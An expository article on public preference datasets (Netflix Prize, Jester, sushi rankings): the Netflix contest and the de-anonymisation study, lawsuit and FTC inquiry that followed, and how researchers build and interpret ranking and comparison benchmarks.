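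BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its winning entry on 26 July 2009. The Ensemble, another merger of teams, submitted a rival entry twenty minutes later. Their test scores, 0.856704 and 0.856714, tied when rounded to four decimal places as the rules required, so the earlier entry won.

After almost three years, the winners' RMSE on the test set was 0.0958 stars lower than Cinematch's, on a scale where the smallest step is a whole star. If a system predicted only whole stars and never missed by more than one, it would be wrong on about 91 predictions in 100 with Cinematch's RMSE and about 73 with the winners'. Feuerverger and colleagues think that 10% is close to the best possible improvement on these data, because people's inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can predict their ratings.

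The leaderboard seems to have distorted the top scores very little. Cinematch, which was not competing, scored 0.0011 worse on the test set than on the quiz set, and the winning entry scored 0.0013 worse. Tuning to the quiz ratings can therefore have improved the winners' quiz score by only about 0.0002, unless the test ratings happened to suit their methods unusually well.

### How a few films can identify a person

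When the contest opened, Netflix said on its website that the data contained no private customer information. It added that even someone who knew all her own ratings and their dates probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data, because Netflix had released less than a tenth of its data and altered some of that. Two weeks later, Narayanan and Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas at Austin, finished the first draft of a study disputing this.

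Their method starts with a few facts about a person, such as some films she has seen, roughly what she thought of them and roughly when she rated them. A program scores every record in the dataset by how well it matches these facts. Matches on obscure films count for more, because fewer people have rated them. A film with 100 ratings gets about 2.6 times the weight of one with 200,000. If the best record's lead over the second best is too small compared with the spread of scores, the program reports no match.

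To measure how much an attacker would need to know, Narayanan and Shmatikov took records from the dataset, gave the program a few details from each, and checked whether it could find the right record:

- With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, it could single out 99% of records.
- With only two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it could single out 68%.
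- With no dates at all, it could single out 84% if the attacker knew eight films outside the 500 most-rated, including two mistakes.

They also repeated the search after removing the correct record. The program usually reported no match and rarely picked out the wrong person. This matters because Netflix had released the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so an attacker's target would often be missing.

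The method works because hardly any two subscribers have rated similar sets of films. Altering the ratings heavily would have protected subscribers, but it would also have damaged the patterns that contestants needed to predict people's tastes. Netflix altered the ratings only lightly, and Narayanan and Shmatikov found two acquaintances in the dataset from their full rating histories, which Netflix's website had said was unlikely to be possible.

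### What the study proved about named people

The most publicised experiment used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where people post public film ratings, often under their own names. Narayanan and Shmatikov searched the Netflix data for records that matched the ratings of a few dozen IMDb users. Two users had very strong matches. The best record scored 28 standard deviations above the second best for one user and 15 for the other, compared with no more than 2 for nearly all the other users.

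Leads this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had no way to confirm that the records belonged to those two people. They also didn't claim to know what share of IMDb users they could identify. The editor of KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, objected in a note that the method seemed far from exposing every subscriber and might expose only a few extreme cases with unusual tastes.

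The objection is fair as a reading of the IMDb experiment, but two matches are not obviously a poor result. If the sample had 48 users and all of them subscribed to Netflix, only about six would have been among the eighth of subscribers whose ratings were released, and some of those six might have rated few films on both sites. The experiments on the dataset itself are better evidence of how many subscribers were at risk. They suggest that nearly all were, if somebody knew enough about what they had watched. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that a conversation with a colleague about films could be enough.

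Their conclusions about the first IMDb user's character are weaker. They inferred his political views from his strong opinions of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary about Noam Chomsky, and noted that he gave one star to both works they found with mainly gay themes. A low rating may only mean that he thought a film was bad. But if the match was correct, anyone with the dataset could see films he had chosen not to rate in public and draw conclusions about him, whether true or not.

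### The second contest, the regulator and the lawsuit

According to Narayanan and Shmatikov's open letter to Netflix (2010), the company called their claims "absolutely without merit". On 6 August 2009, Netflix announced a second contest with more personal data. In *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, the law professor Paul Ohm quoted a description of the new data that included subscribers' ages, genders and postal codes. Ohm didn't blame Netflix for the first release, even with hindsight, but he called the second irresponsible because researchers had known for years how easily such details identify people.

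The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, contacted Netflix on 13 October 2009. In a letter on 3 November, its staff said they were worried that people could identify subscribers in the new data, and that the release might conflict with what Netflix had told customers about how it would share their information.

Four subscribers sued Netflix in a federal court in California on 17 December, arguing that it had released subscribers' ratings without their consent. The complaint covered the roughly 480,000 people in the first dataset, according to a law firm's summary, Proskauer's *Netflix sued for largest voluntary privacy breach to date* (2009). The four relied partly on the Video Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that bars video rental firms from publicly sharing customers' film preferences, according to Associated Press' *Privacy issues nix Netflix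 movie-picking contest* (2010). Courthouse News reports that one of them was a lesbian mother from Ohio who sued as "Jane Doe".

Netflix's privacy policy, which Narayanan and Shmatikov quote, allowed it to disclose film ratings "on an anonymous basis". The dispute was therefore largely about whether the data were anonymous, and no court decided the question. On 12 March 2010, Netflix's chief product officer announced in *Netflix Prize Update* (Hunt, 2010) that the company had settled the lawsuit, reached an understanding with the FTC and cancelled the second contest.

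The FTC made no finding either. Mithal (2010), an associate director there, wrote in a letter closing the inquiry on the same day that the closure did not mean Netflix had or had not broken the law. Netflix had promised not to publish any second dataset openly. It would give the data only to researchers who signed a contract limiting how they could use it, and would add safeguards against identification.

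Narayanan and Shmatikov regretted the cancellation. Their letter suggested that Netflix could have released data only from subscribers who opted in, or let researchers analyse the data online without downloading it. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, replied in a comment that people would extract the data from such a system. He expected companies to share data only with small, vetted groups, which is close to what Netflix had promised the FTC.

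### Where researchers find the data now

Netflix took the original dataset down sometime after the contest ended in September 2009, according to the documentation for *datasets-0.4.0*, a programming library on Hackage. The public record doesn't establish that anyone ordered the removal, though the privacy dispute is the obvious explanation. Hunt's post and Mithal's letter set conditions for future releases but don't mention withdrawing the original dataset.

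By then, many people had copies. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents lists the main archive as a 698-megabyte download. The listing gives Netflix (2009) as the author and leaves the licence field blank. Cornac, a software library for recommender research, links to a copy on the data-sharing site Kaggle. That copy's address includes "netflix-inc", but this doesn't prove that the company posted it.

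Smaller versions of the dataset circulate under the Netflix name. Cornac offers one, and Hackage includes a tiny subset for software development. A researcher can check whether a copy is complete by comparing it with the published totals of 100,480,507 ratings, 480,189 subscribers and 17,770 films.

Repeating a contest score is harder, because it requires the quiz and test ratings. Netflix released these after the contest in a separate file, which the Academic Torrents listing describes but doesn't include. For anyone who has only the main archive, the probe set is the closest substitute, but scores on it aren't directly comparable with leaderboard scores. Töscher and colleagues found that their methods scored 0.003 to 0.009 better on the quiz set than on the probe set, because they could add the probe ratings to the training data before making their final predictions.

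Hiding a random sample of all the ratings is a much worse substitute. It gives more weight to people who rated thousands of films, and it lets a model use later ratings to predict earlier ones. This could matter a lot, since the film averages score 0.044 better on the training set than on the quiz set, which is nearly half of the winners' gain over Cinematch. A new method tested on a random sample could therefore appear to beat the contest's best entries without being more accurate.

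Even a complete copy of the dataset doesn't solve the problem of consent. Jester's users and the sushi survey's respondents gave their answers to researchers or a survey service, whereas Netflix's subscribers rated films to get recommendations. Netflix's promises to the FTC about how it handles its data don't bind people who downloaded the first dataset years ago. A subscriber who objects today could ask one website to delete its copy, but her ratings would remain in all the others.

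## How are the datasets turned into tests of a learning method?

Netflix chose in advance which ratings contestants had to predict and how it would score the predictions. Jester and the sushi data have no official test, so each researcher decides what to hide, what counts as a correct prediction, and whether to add anything to the recorded answers. Some tests use only the judgments people made, while others use those judgments to build simulated people who can answer new questions.

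### Hiding ratings and predicting them

In the simplest design, the researcher removes some ratings from the table, fits a model to the rest, and measures how far the model's predictions are from the removed ratings, usually with root mean squared error (RMSE). The respondents supply all the judgments, and the researcher's main decision is which ratings to remove.

Netflix showed contestants subscribers' earlier ratings and hid recent ones, so a model could learn about each subscriber before predicting her hidden ratings. Goldberg and colleagues instead left some people out of the fitting entirely and predicted their ratings from the gauge set alone. This is closer to a website's situation when a new visitor arrives. Matrix factorisation needs an extra step in this kind of test, because fitting produces no numbers for a person whose ratings it didn't use. The researcher has to reveal a few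 of that person's ratings and estimate the numbers from them.

Hidden ratings can leak into the model if the researcher uses them when preparing the data. Many methods first subtract each person's average rating, to correct for people who rate everything high. Suppose a person has rated five jokes, one rating is hidden, and the other four average 2. If the researcher calculates her average from all five ratings and gets 3, the hidden rating must be 7, because the five ratings add up to 15 and the visible ones to 8. A model could use these averages to work out the hidden rating without learning anything about her sense of humour. The researcher should therefore calculate the average from the visible ratings only.

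### Turning ratings into comparisons

Bradley-Terry models learn from comparisons, so researchers have to convert Jester or Netflix ratings into comparisons before testing a model on them. Suppose a Jester user rates joke A 7.2, joke B 6.9 and joke C −3.0.

Under the hard rule, the higher-rated joke is always counted as preferred. The user therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, and the 0.3-point gap between A and B counts as much as the 10.2-point gap between A and C. On Jester's rating bar, 0.3 points is about three positions out of 200, so A may be rated above B only because one click landed slightly further to the right.

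The logistic rule puts the ratings into the Bradley-Terry formula, after dividing the gap by a scale:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((a − b) / s))

Here a and b are the two ratings, and s is the scale, in rating points, that the researcher chooses. A program then draws simulated answers with these probabilities.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Hard rule | Logistic rule, s = 1 | Logistic rule, s = 5 |
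|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 100% | 57% | 51% |
| B over C | 9.9 | 100% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| A over C | 10.2 | 100% | over 99.9% | 88% |

The chosen scale therefore sets how noisy the simulated person is. With a scale of 1, she almost never picks the joke she disliked over one she enjoyed, but with a scale of 5 she does so about one time in eight. At that scale, her three answers also form a cycle about one time in ten, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which her ratings could never produce.

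The scale also limits how well any method can score. If a test includes each of the three pairs equally often, a forecaster who knew all the probabilities would be right 100% of the time under the hard rule, 86% with a scale of 1, and 76% with a scale of 5. We can't tell from the user's ratings which scale is correct, because she rated each joke only once.

Star ratings add the problem of ties, which are unavoidable once a person has rated more than five films. Researchers can handle a tied pair in several ways:

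- They can drop it.
- They can pick a winner at random, which is also what the logistic rule does when the gap is zero.
- They can give a model half a point for either answer.
- They can use a model that predicts ties as a third outcome.

How the researcher handles ties changes the score. Suppose someone gives five films 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2 stars. Three of the ten pairs are tied. A model that orders the other seven correctly scores 100% if the researcher drops the ties, 85% if each tie earns half a point, and 85% on average if the researcher picks the winners of ties at random. Dropping ties probably also makes the test easier, because it removes many of the pairs where the person's preference was weakest.

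### Hiding comparisons

Once the data consist of comparisons, a researcher can fit a model to some of them and measure its pairwise accuracy on the others. The sushi rankings are convenient for this because each ranking of ten kinds contains 45 comparisons and no ties.

However, if researchers hide pairs at random, the visible pairs reveal many of the answers. If the visible data show that a woman prefers tuna to eel and eel to squid, it follows that she prefers tuna to squid. When only one of the 45 pairs in a ranking is hidden, the others reveal the answer unless the two kinds of sushi are next to each other in the ranking. Only nine pairs are adjacent, so any model that can chain comparisons together can work out the other 36. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues avoided this by revealing the order of four items and asking about two others.

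Pooling everyone's pairs also gives some people much more influence than others. A Jester user who rated 100 jokes supplies 4,950 pairs, almost eight times the 630 supplied by a user who rated 36. Researchers can correct for this by drawing the same number of pairs from each person.

### Scoring a model of the whole population

Some models give a probability to every possible ranking, which describes how a population ranks things but doesn't predict what any particular person will say. To test one, a researcher hides some people's rankings from it, then scores it on them with the same logarithmic penalty used to fit a Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier Plackett-Luce example, the order tuna, squid, cucumber had a probability of 0.49, so each person who gave that order would add 0.71 to the penalty. For ten kinds of sushi, a model that treats every order as equally likely has a penalty of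 15.1 per ranking, and a useful model must average less than this. Memorising the training data doesn't work, because the penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an order that appears in the test.

Another approach is to generate new rankings from the model and check whether they resemble real ones. Shi (2026) did this with sushi set A in *Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data*. Shi randomly split the 5,000 rankings into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and fitted a model with four types of taste. Each person's scores are a weighted mixture of the four types, so one diner might be 70% the first type and 30% the second. The model learns how these weights vary across the population, draws weights for invented diners, and uses Plackett-Luce to produce a ranking for each.

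Shi then compared how often each kind of sushi appeared in the top five of the real and generated rankings. If fatty tuna is in the top five of 80% of real rankings and 76% of generated ones, the gap is 0.04. The top-five error combines these gaps the way RMSE does. The pairwise error is calculated the same way, but from gaps in the share of rankings that place one kind above another. Shi's two baselines, GMVAE and GPVAE, are neural networks that learn to generate data similar to their training data.

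| Method | Top-five error | Pairwise error |
|---|---|---|
| Shi's model | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| GMVAE | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| GPVAE | 0.123 | 0.133 |

These figures are for 1,000 generated rankings. Even a perfect model would have some error, because two random samples of 1,000 people from the same population differ by chance. Chance alone could produce a pairwise error of up to about 0.022, roughly half that of Shi's model.

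The low pairwise error doesn't show that the model captures how preferences for different items depend on each other, though Shi takes it as evidence of this. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that pairwise results alone can't reveal such correlations. A better check would compare how often people who rank sea urchin highly also rank salmon roe highly in the generated and real data. The comparison with the baselines also doesn't show how much the four types improve the fit, because neither baseline is an ordinary Plackett-Luce model with one set of scores for everyone.

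Shi's description of the four types is less reliable than the error figures. It lists octopus as a favourite of one type, but octopus isn't one of the ten kinds in set A. Some of the numbers in the data were probably matched to the wrong names, perhaps those of set B, so the finding that egg is widely popular may be about a different kind of sushi. This mistake wouldn't affect the error figures, which don't depend on the names.

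### Choosing which question to ask next

Some methods select which questions to put to people, which is useful when answers are slow or expensive to collect. Testing these methods on recorded data is awkward because they may select a comparison that nobody made, or select the same one twice. Researchers usually simulate the answers, so the test is semi-synthetic, combining real judgments with simulated ones.

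*PARWiS* (Bhandari, 2026) tests a method of this kind, also called PARWiS, that Sheth and Rajkumar introduced in 2021. The method tries to find the best item in a set from very few comparisons. Bhandari picked 20 Jester jokes at random, averaged each joke's ratings, and applied a logistic function to the difference between two jokes' averages to get the probability that one beats the other. The paper doesn't state the scale.

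PARWiS first makes 19 comparisons to produce a rough ranking of the 20 jokes. It then repeatedly selects the comparison that would disrupt this ranking most, and updates the ranking with the result. After a total of 40, 60 or 80 comparisons, it outputs a winner. The 20 jokes form 190 pairs, so even 80 comparisons cover fewer than half of them.

The table shows how often each method found the joke with the highest average rating in 30 runs. Double Thompson Sampling is an established method that chooses pairs by sampling from its current probability distribution over which jokes are better.

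| Method | 40 comparisons | 60 comparisons | 80 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARWiS | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 17% | 23% | 47% |
| Random pairs | 3% | 0% | 7% |

PARWiS did well with 40 comparisons, but doubling the budget didn't improve its result. The average position of the jokes it picked was exactly the same at all three budgets, which suggests that it stopped changing its choice of winner early on. The random baseline also looks wrong. The jokes it picked had an average position between 9.4 and 10.7 out of 20, and picking a joke blindly would give 10.5. Even randomly chosen comparisons contain some information about which jokes are good, so the baseline probably didn't use their results when it picked a winner. The lead over this baseline is therefore weak evidence that PARWiS chooses useful comparisons.

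The test's difficulty depends heavily on the researcher's choices. In Bhandari's test, the best joke beats the second best 81% of the time, by the paper's measure of difficulty. The figure is only 57% for Sheth and Rajkumar's Jester test, which Bhandari meant to match. With 20 popular films from MovieLens, another public set of film ratings, it was 53%, and PARWiS found the winner in only 17% of runs.

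Averaging the ratings also removes disagreement between people. Suppose everyone rates one joke 0, while 70% of people rate another joke 1 and the other 30% rate it −5. Most people prefer the second joke, but its average is −0.8, so with a scale of 1 the simulated answers favour the first joke 69% of the time. PARWiS therefore learns about the average ratings, and its simulated answers don't represent the taste of any individual user or of the majority.

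### Using respondents as simulated customers and diners

Researchers can use the sushi rankings to simulate choices without a logistic rule. If a restaurant offers squid, egg and tuna roll, a simulated customer buys whichever ranks highest in a real respondent's ranking. Researchers can also treat the rankings as ballots and compare the winners under different voting rules.

*Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* uses simulated customers to study which kinds of sushi a restaurant should offer to earn the most. Half of the customers want no sushi, and the rest buy only from their top five or top seven kinds. The simulation has 2,000 customers and 600 periods. In each period, the restaurant offers between three and six kinds, and ten randomly chosen visits take place, for an average of three visits per customer. The competing methods use these sales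 to predict what customers would buy from other menus.

In the Markov chain model, a customer starts with one kind of sushi in mind. If it isn't on the menu, she switches to another with some probability, and continues until she reaches a kind that is available or leaves. Unlike the logit model, the Markov chain model can represent a customer who usually turns to ordinary tuna when there is no fatty tuna. The Markov chain methods generally predicted the simulated choices better than the logit methods. Knowing which purchases came from the same customer also improved the Markov chain methods' predictions, especially when there were few customers to learn from.

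The cut-off affects how often customers find nothing they want. If a menu has three kinds chosen at random, this happens 8.3% of the time to a customer who accepts only her top five, but 0.8% of the time to one who accepts her top seven. The survey didn't ask respondents where they would stop, so the data don't show which figure is more realistic.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the sushi rankings to study when a short menu helps diners who sometimes misjudge their own tastes. A short menu helps a diner if it removes something she would have ordered by mistake, and hurts her if it removes her favourite. Song and colleagues kept only five of the ten kinds of sushi to save computing time. They then simulated an algorithm that offers every diner the same three.

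This test also needs a value for each kind, so Song and colleagues gave a diner's first choice among the five a 4, her second a 3, and so on down to 0. This makes all the steps equal, and it gives her favourite of the five a 4 even if she ranked it sixth of the original ten.

The researchers also had to decide how often diners make mistakes. They point out that one can't tell from the sushi data whether people have different tastes or report the same taste with errors. They assumed that every respondent reported their ranking without error, then simulated mistakes by sometimes swapping items in it, making a ranking less likely the more pairs it reversed. If some of the differences between respondents were really errors, this simulation exaggerates how much diners disagree.

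As the simulated diners became more accurate, a fixed menu eventually helped fewer of them. At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest total value helped substantially fewer people than the other menus. One of the other menus used the top three kinds of sushi from the most common ranking, and it did fairly well on both total value and the number of people helped.

### Simulating an experiment with jokes

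An adaptive experiment changes what it shows people as the results come in. A website that tests jokes this way would show the ones that seem funnier more often. Its visitors would see better jokes, but the jokes that did badly at first would get few ratings, which would make the results harder to analyse.

In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) developed a way to estimate how much an organisation would gain by choosing each person's treatment individually, compared with a baseline such as choosing at random. Their method gives more weight to results from treatments that the experiment was unlikely to assign. In a joke experiment, if a visitor had a 10% chance of seeing a joke, her rating of it would count ten times as much as if she had been certain to see it.

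Researchers tested the method partly on semi-synthetic data generated from Jester. Jester suits this purpose because a joke can serve as a treatment and a person's rating as its outcome. In a medical trial, nobody finds out how a patient would have responded to a treatment she didn't receive. But a Jester user who rated all 100 jokes has recorded her response to every one, so a researcher can calculate what any rule for choosing jokes would have achieved.

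A researcher can then repeat the simulated experiment many times and count how often the method's confidence interval contains the true gain. A 95% interval should contain it in about 95% of runs. Whitehouse and colleagues report that their intervals usually contained the true gain as often as they should, and were narrower than those of the other methods they tested.

### The case for semi-synthetic tests

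Four of these five studies simulate part of their data, while Shi's compares its model's output with rankings from real people.

| Study | What respondents supplied | What researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Bhandari | Joke ratings | The choice of 20 jokes, the logistic rule and its scale, every simulated answer |
| Shi | Rankings of ten kinds of sushi | The split into training and test data, the four-type model, the error measures |
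| *Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* | Rankings of ten kinds of sushi | The "no sushi" option and its 50% share, the cut-offs, the menus, the visits |
| Song and colleagues | The order of five kinds of sushi | The values from 4 to 0, the assumption of error-free answers, the simulated mistakes |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Joke ratings | The simulated adaptive experiment |

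The main advantage of adding simulated parts is that the researcher knows the right answer. Ten kinds of sushi can form 1,023 different menus, and in the restaurant simulation the researcher can calculate exactly what share of customers would buy each kind from any of them. Sales records from a real restaurant would cover only the menus it had offered, and would give only estimates even for those. A real adaptive experiment also couldn't show whether a confidence interval contained the true gain, because nobody would know the true gain.

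Real rankings also give the simulation a more realistic mix of tastes than researchers are likely to invent. The restaurant study includes invented populations for comparison. In some, customers follow one of ten or 100 random orderings, and in others they follow 2,000 orderings scattered around a single central one. The 5,000 sushi respondents have 3,273 different top-five lists. If they had ranked the sushi at random, there would be about 4,600. Their tastes clearly overlap, but a handful of lists couldn't describe them. With real rankings, the researchers didn't have to guess how much overlap to include.

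But a semi-synthetic test can favour a method whose assumptions match the simulation. One of the new methods in the restaurant study assumes that each customer has a fixed order of preference, and the simulated customers always follow theirs. The researchers leave tests on real customers, who may contradict themselves, for future work.

Running a simulation under several assumptions can show which results depend on them. When customers accepted their top seven kinds, the new Markov chain methods designed menus for individual customers that earned almost as much as possible. When customers accepted only their top five, the menus fell short of the highest possible earnings, and they got worse as the methods received data from more customers. It would be easy to check Bhandari's test in the same way by changing the scale of the logistic rule. If PARWiS beat Double Thompson Sampling at every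 plausible scale, its lead wouldn't depend on how noisy Bhandari had made the simulated answers.

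## Can the datasets tell a better method from a worse one?

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues ran the same test on Jester, the sushi rankings, the Netflix ratings and MovieLens, so their results are the most direct evidence on this question. The test identified several methods that work badly, but the simple logit, which makes the same predictions for everyone, scored within 0.02 of the best method on every dataset.

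### Why pairs cannot show which tastes go together

The study started with its theorem about isolated pairwise comparisons, each of which shows only which of two items one unknown person prefers. If fatty tuna, ordinary tuna and cucumber roll are equally popular, every pair therefore splits 50–50, whether people who love one tuna also love the other or dislike it.

Asking people to pick their favourite of all three items distinguishes these cases. The table is based on the assumptions that the values people place on the three items are normally distributed with equal spread, and that taste for cucumber roll is unrelated to taste for tuna.

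| Tastes for the two tunas | Result for every pair | Pick fatty tuna | Pick ordinary tuna | Pick cucumber roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 50–50 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Unrelated | 50–50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Almost identical | 50–50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

When tastes for the two tunas are almost identical, the tunas appeal to the same people, and cucumber roll is chosen half the time, as with the red and blue buses.

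Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond equally popular items. For any correlated probit with three or more items, infinitely many others give the same pairwise probabilities. Adding choices out of three solves the problem because, together with the pairwise results, they determine how common each full ordering is. Everyone who prefers ordinary tuna to cucumber roll either ranks ordinary tuna first or ranks only fatty tuna above it. The share who rank fatty tuna first, ordinary tuna second and cucumber roll third is therefore the share who prefer ordinary tuna to cucumber roll minus the share who pick ordinary tuna out of three. If tastes are unrelated, all six orderings are equally common, and this share is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

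Learning correlations takes a lot of data. For 100 items, a logit has 100 parameters and a correlated probit has 5,150. The number of choices needed to fit the probit grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and halving the error takes about four times as many choices.

The theorem applies to comparisons that can't be linked to each other. If a researcher knows that the same woman preferred both tunas to egg, her answers are evidence that the two tastes go together. All three datasets link each person's judgments, so the limitation comes from how a researcher uses the data. A method that keeps the links can learn correlations without data on choices among three options.

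### A test that most methods nearly tie on

In the main test, a model sees how one person ordered four items and predicts which of two others that person prefers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues compared five methods:

- The logit ignores the four-item order and always predicts the more popular item.
- The pairwise probit allows correlated tastes, but learns them from isolated pairs.
- The best-of-three probit is the same model fitted to choices out of three.
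- Matrix completion, a form of matrix factorisation, fills in the missing ratings of the people in the training data. It then counts how many of them have preferences that fit each possible answer.
- The direct method does the same counting on the recorded judgments, without filling anything in.

The table shows each method's median accuracy. Guessing would score 0.50. These versions of the models give each item its own parameters and use no description of the item. The Netflix rows differ in how many ratings a film needed to be included.

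| Dataset | Logit | Matrix completion | Direct | Pairwise probit | Best-of-three probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Sushi, set A | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Sushi, set B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Netflix, 10,000 ratings | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Netflix, 100,000 ratings | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Netflix, 150,000 ratings | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
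| MovieLens, three versions | 0.59–0.62 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.59–0.61 |

The paper's abstract claims improved personalisation on real data. This is true if the comparison is with the pairwise probit, which the best-of-three probit outperforms in every row. That result supports the theorem, but the pairwise probit is a weak baseline, since the logit also outperforms it in every row. In simulations, the pairwise probit estimated correlations that didn't exist, which would explain why it does worse than the logit, a model that assumes no correlations.

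The best-of-three probit gains 0.02 over the logit on sushi set A and nothing on Jester or Netflix. The body of the paper calls the improvement over the logit "modest", which is a better summary than the abstract's.

The direct method failed on sushi set B, scoring 0.50, because it had no matching respondents to count and could only guess. Each person ranked only ten of the 100 kinds. If the survey had assigned those ten at random, the chance that another respondent had ranked the same six kinds would be about one in six million.

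Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also repeated the test with only three judgments per person in the training data. The logit matched or beat the best-of-three probit on all three datasets, with 0.55 against 0.54 on Jester and 0.64 against 0.62 on sushi set A, although three judgments make exactly one choice out of three and so might seem to suit the probit. The probit probably had too little data for its extra parameters, because each person supplied only one set of three, whereas a full ranking of ten items contains 120. Matrix completion did much worse, falling from 0.67 to 0.53 on set A.

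### The same accuracy, a different menu

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then used their models to choose menus from sushi set A. The aim was to maximise the average value of the best item on the menu to each diner. For a menu with one item, all the models chose fatty tuna. For two items, the logit chose fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, while the best-of-three probit chose sea urchin and one kind of tuna. (The paper calls it "maguro (fatty tuna)", but maguro is ordinary tuna, so it isn't clear which kind the model chose.)

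In the fitted probit, sea urchin divides people, and those who like it tend to like tuna less. Once a menu has one tuna, a second adds little, while sea urchin gives a different group something they love. More people in the test data found their favourite sushi on the probit's menus of two and three items. The researchers acknowledge that this measure doesn't show how much better off those people were, since some may hardly care whether they get their first or second choice.

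An invented population of 100 diners shows how two models can have the same accuracy and choose different menus:

| Diners | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Fatty tuna | Ordinary tuna | Sea urchin |
| 25 | Ordinary tuna | Fatty tuna | Sea urchin |
| 20 | Sea urchin | Fatty tuna | Ordinary tuna |
| 20 | Sea urchin | Ordinary tuna | Fatty tuna |

Among 100 diners, 55 prefer fatty tuna to ordinary tuna, and 60 prefer each tuna to sea urchin. A two-item menu chosen with a logit would therefore have the two tunas, which include the favourite of 60 diners. A menu of fatty tuna and sea urchin would include the favourite of 75. A model that accounts for the two tunas appealing to the same people can identify the better menu. But for a stranger's choice between two items, both models predict the majority's choice, so both are right 58% of the time.

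Accuracy also ignores how confident a prediction is. Suppose half of all diners prefer tuna to squid with a probability of 90% and the other half with a probability of 55%. A model that can tell the two groups apart still predicts tuna for everyone, so it has the same accuracy, 72.5%, as a model that gives everyone the average probability. The logarithmic penalty is lower for the model that can tell the groups apart, averaging 0.51 compared with 0.59 for the other.

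A near-tie in pairwise accuracy shows that two models are about equally good at predicting which item in a random pair a person prefers. That may be all a particular application needs, but it isn't evidence that the models are equally useful. Someone designing a menu, for example, needs to know which items appeal to different people, and the accuracy table contains very little information about that.

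### Do people simply agree too much?

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the modest gain over the logit to large differences in the items' average popularity. If nearly everyone prefers fatty tuna to cucumber roll, personalising a model can improve its predictions only slightly. The sushi results fit this explanation fairly well. On set A, the best methods beat guessing by 18 percentage points, and the logit beats it by 16.

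However, their own simulations show that popular items don't necessarily hide the benefit of personalising. When they gave simulated items different average values and random correlations, the logit scored 0.63 and the best-of-three probit 0.71. Without the correlations, both scored 0.70 and the pairwise probit fell slightly behind. This is much closer to the real results, so the correlations in the real data must be weak, or hard to use when a model sees only four judgments.

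For Jester in particular, shared taste is a poor explanation of why the best-of-three probit did no better than the logit. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* compares jokes with faces, artworks, photographs and smells, and people agreed least about the jokes. A joke's average rating had a correlation of 0.34 with an individual's ratings, compared with 0.59 in one set of face ratings and about 0.44 for artworks. Differences between the jokes' averages accounted for 8% of the variation in Jester ratings, so there is plenty of disagreement for a personalised method to explain.

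### Four judgments are not much to go on

A more likely explanation for Jester is that ratings of four jokes give little information about a person's sense of humour. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, the advantage of collaborative filtering over the average opinion grew as the method was given more of a person's ratings. The method weights other people's ratings so that their combined departures from the average match the new person's on the known jokes, then uses the same weights to predict that person's other ratings.

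The study measures this advantage in correlation, which can't be compared directly with pairwise accuracy. If predictions and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of r corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which gives these approximate figures:

| Known jokes | Correlation with the person's ratings | Equivalent pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (average opinion) | 0.34 | 0.61 |
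| 20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The first row agrees with the logit's 0.61 in the other study, which suggests that the conversion is reasonable. If 20 jokes add only about two percentage points, four jokes may well add less than one. In that case, we should expect a tie at two decimal places even if the personalised model is good.

The increase from 20 jokes to 100 may be partly due to differences between people. Only those who rated more than 100 jokes can appear in the last row, and they may be keener or more consistent than other visitors. A cleaner test would use the same people throughout and vary only how many of their ratings the model is given.

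The Netflix results also suggest that useful information exists but that four films rarely provide it. The best-of-three probit learned plausible correlations, such as 0.57 between the two *Kill Bill* films and −0.41 between *Miss Congeniality* and *The Matrix*. Knowing that someone loved the first *Kill Bill* should help to predict how they feel about the second, but four randomly chosen films will seldom include one so closely related to either film in the question. These examples are also among the most extreme correlations, and most are weaker.

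Inconsistency in people's ratings limits how accurate any method can be. But it can't fully explain the tie on Jester, because predictions there keep improving as the model is given more ratings.

### Are the models too weak?

For sushi set A, the direct method provides a check. Four items have 24 possible orders, so even if the researchers trained on only half of the 5,000 respondents, about 100 people on average would share any given order. The direct method can use the majority ranking of the other two items among those people as its prediction, without any assumption about how tastes are related.

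With around 100 matching people, the method will sometimes get the majority wrong by chance. This mostly happens when opinion is almost evenly split, so choosing the wrong side lowers accuracy only slightly. The total loss is at most about two percentage points, so no method given only the four-item order could score much above 0.70 on this test, and the best-of-three probit already scores 0.68. A more sophisticated model could hardly improve on that without more information about each person.

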